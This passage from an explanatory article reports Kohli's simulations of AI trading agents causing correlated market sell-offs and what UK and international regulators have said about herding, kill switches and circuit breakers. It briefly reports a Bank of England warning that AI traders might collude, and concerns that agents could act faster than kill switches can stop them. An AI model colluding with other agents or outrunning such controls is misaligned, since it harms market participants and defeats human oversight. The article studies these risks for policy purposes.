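Kohli also compared the AI agents with an older type of automated adviser that has the same views but reviews each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The AI agents caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much tail liquidation as the older adviser. The older adviser also ignores small changes in a portfolio and doesn't trade more after large market moves, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from staggering.

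### Why more providers did not help

An agent that favors one share usually sells others to buy it. If thousands of agents favor the same share, its price rises and the prices of the others fall, but the market as a whole barely moves. The whole market falls when agents sell shares for cash, and in this simulation they do so mainly because of the risk rules.

Shared views still matter for single securities. When Kohli made the agents act more strongly on their views, extreme five-day moves in individual shares grew from 3.9% to 4.85%, while tail liquidation hardly changed. Kohli therefore recommends using a variety of models to reduce crowding in particular shares, but the evidence is weak. When agents acted strongly on their views, switching to ten equal providers reduced those extreme moves by only 3% (±5).

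The evidence is much clearer for a compromised provider. A false report or a hacked data feed can make agents pessimistic about every share at once, so they all sell. When Kohli gave one provider's agents a false pessimistic view for five days, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider had 80% of clients, and by 0.19% if it had 10%. When the same false view reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% in both cases. Having more providers limits the damage from one provider's error, but not the damage from an error they all share.

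### What the result depends on

The agents in the simulation follow fixed rules and are not language models. They all use the same risk model, whichever provider they have, so changing providers almost certainly won't change how the risk rules respond. If each provider wrote its own risk rules, a market with more providers would have more varied rules, and tail liquidation might fall.

The square-root assumption also matters. Suppose the agents sell one unit each of two shares. If neither share has any outstanding orders, both prices fall by 1. But if crowded views have already left four units of unabsorbed buying in one share and four of unabsorbed selling in the other, their prices start at +2 and −2. The same sales then move them to √3 and −√5, an average fall of about 0.25. Crowding in individual shares can therefore reduce the price fall from a market-wide sale, and tail liquidation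 was slightly lower when views were more concentrated. This relationship became much weaker when Kohli made the price effect proportional to the amount traded, although the estimates are imprecise.

The benefit of the three combined measures is less sensitive to such choices. It stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli varied 14 assumptions one at a time, including the price effect and the number of clients. The financial effect on clients is less certain. They were slightly better off in the main runs, but estimates in the other runs ranged from a loss of 1.03 percentage points a year to a gain of 2.73, and none differed clearly from zero.

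None of these runs include investors who might anticipate the agents' sales, and who could soften a fall by buying or deepen it by selling first. The agents also don't watch one another, so the simulation doesn't test any measures against contagion. This may be why Kohli found no tipping point with agents holding up to 15% of the market, whereas Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed panel that about 6% was enough to synchronise a market where agents could observe everything.

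### What authorities have said and done

The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that AI could lead traders to take increasingly correlated positions. They might use the same few models or data sets, or independently arrive at similar designs. In a crisis, traders who had borrowed to invest might then all have to sell at once, partly because no firm considers how its own sales affect the whole market. At the time, firms described only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous.

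The Bank of England also gave reasons why AI might make markets safer. Better risk management could leave fewer firms exposed to a sudden fall, and more customised investments could make portfolios less alike. Kohli's results cast some doubt on whether either would reduce market-wide selling. The risk rules that protect each client caused most of the selling, and more personal views didn't reduce it.

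The Bank plans to monitor market volatility, among other things, but volatility may not reveal the problem. In Kohli's simulation, annual volatility was 19.5% without AI agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market. An index that combined the agents' total trading with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices worked better. It explained 56% of the variation in later tail liquidation across simulated economies, while the concentration of providers explained none.

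Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. The committee called for AI-specific stress tests, and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, so that regulators could oversee the services they provide to finance. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism that April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She said the Bank was analysing AI scenarios and working on simulations of herding among trading agents. The Treasury had not yet designated any company.

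*Project Logos* (2026), launched in June, is a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) project in partnership with Germany's Bundesbank. It will test which conditions make language models' investment decisions more or less correlated. The models will manage portfolios in a simulated market and be compared with managers that follow fixed rules. The partners have announced the design but no results.

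Later that month, in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Breeden presented this as a question for the simulations to explore, not as a plan, and also asked whether agents' own objectives could include public policy goals such as market stability. According to the speech, trading firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

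A halt would interrupt the cycle in which falling prices trigger more sales, but it wouldn't correct a false report that the agents had all read, so they might resume selling when the market reopened. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, the consortium's industry and academic members thought that agents might act too fast for existing kill switches and circuit breakers, and some worried that switching a system off could disrupt critical functions. According to the June minutes, members also argued that supervisors would need to compare firms, because some errors spread too gradually for any single firm to notice.

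Kohli's participation breaker would need the same kind of information, since no firm knows how much all the agents are trading. Kohli proposes that firms combine their totals through a system that adds random noise to hide individual clients' trades. In simulations representing ten million clients, the breaker worked as well with the noise as without it. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the breaker on an extra 23% of days.

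The Bank returned to the subject in November. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI traders might collude and make it harder to find buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information.

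It may also be hard to predict how AI traders will respond to any new rule. Foucault told the Atlanta Fed panel about an experiment in which learning algorithms set prices in an artificial market. The researchers changed the smallest step by which prices could move and used economic theory to predict the result, but the algorithms behaved quite differently. Foucault concluded that researchers should run many more such experiments before they rely on theory to design rules for these markets. Kedrosky had no good answer when asked what to do about markets that increasingly reflect AI's views instead of people's.
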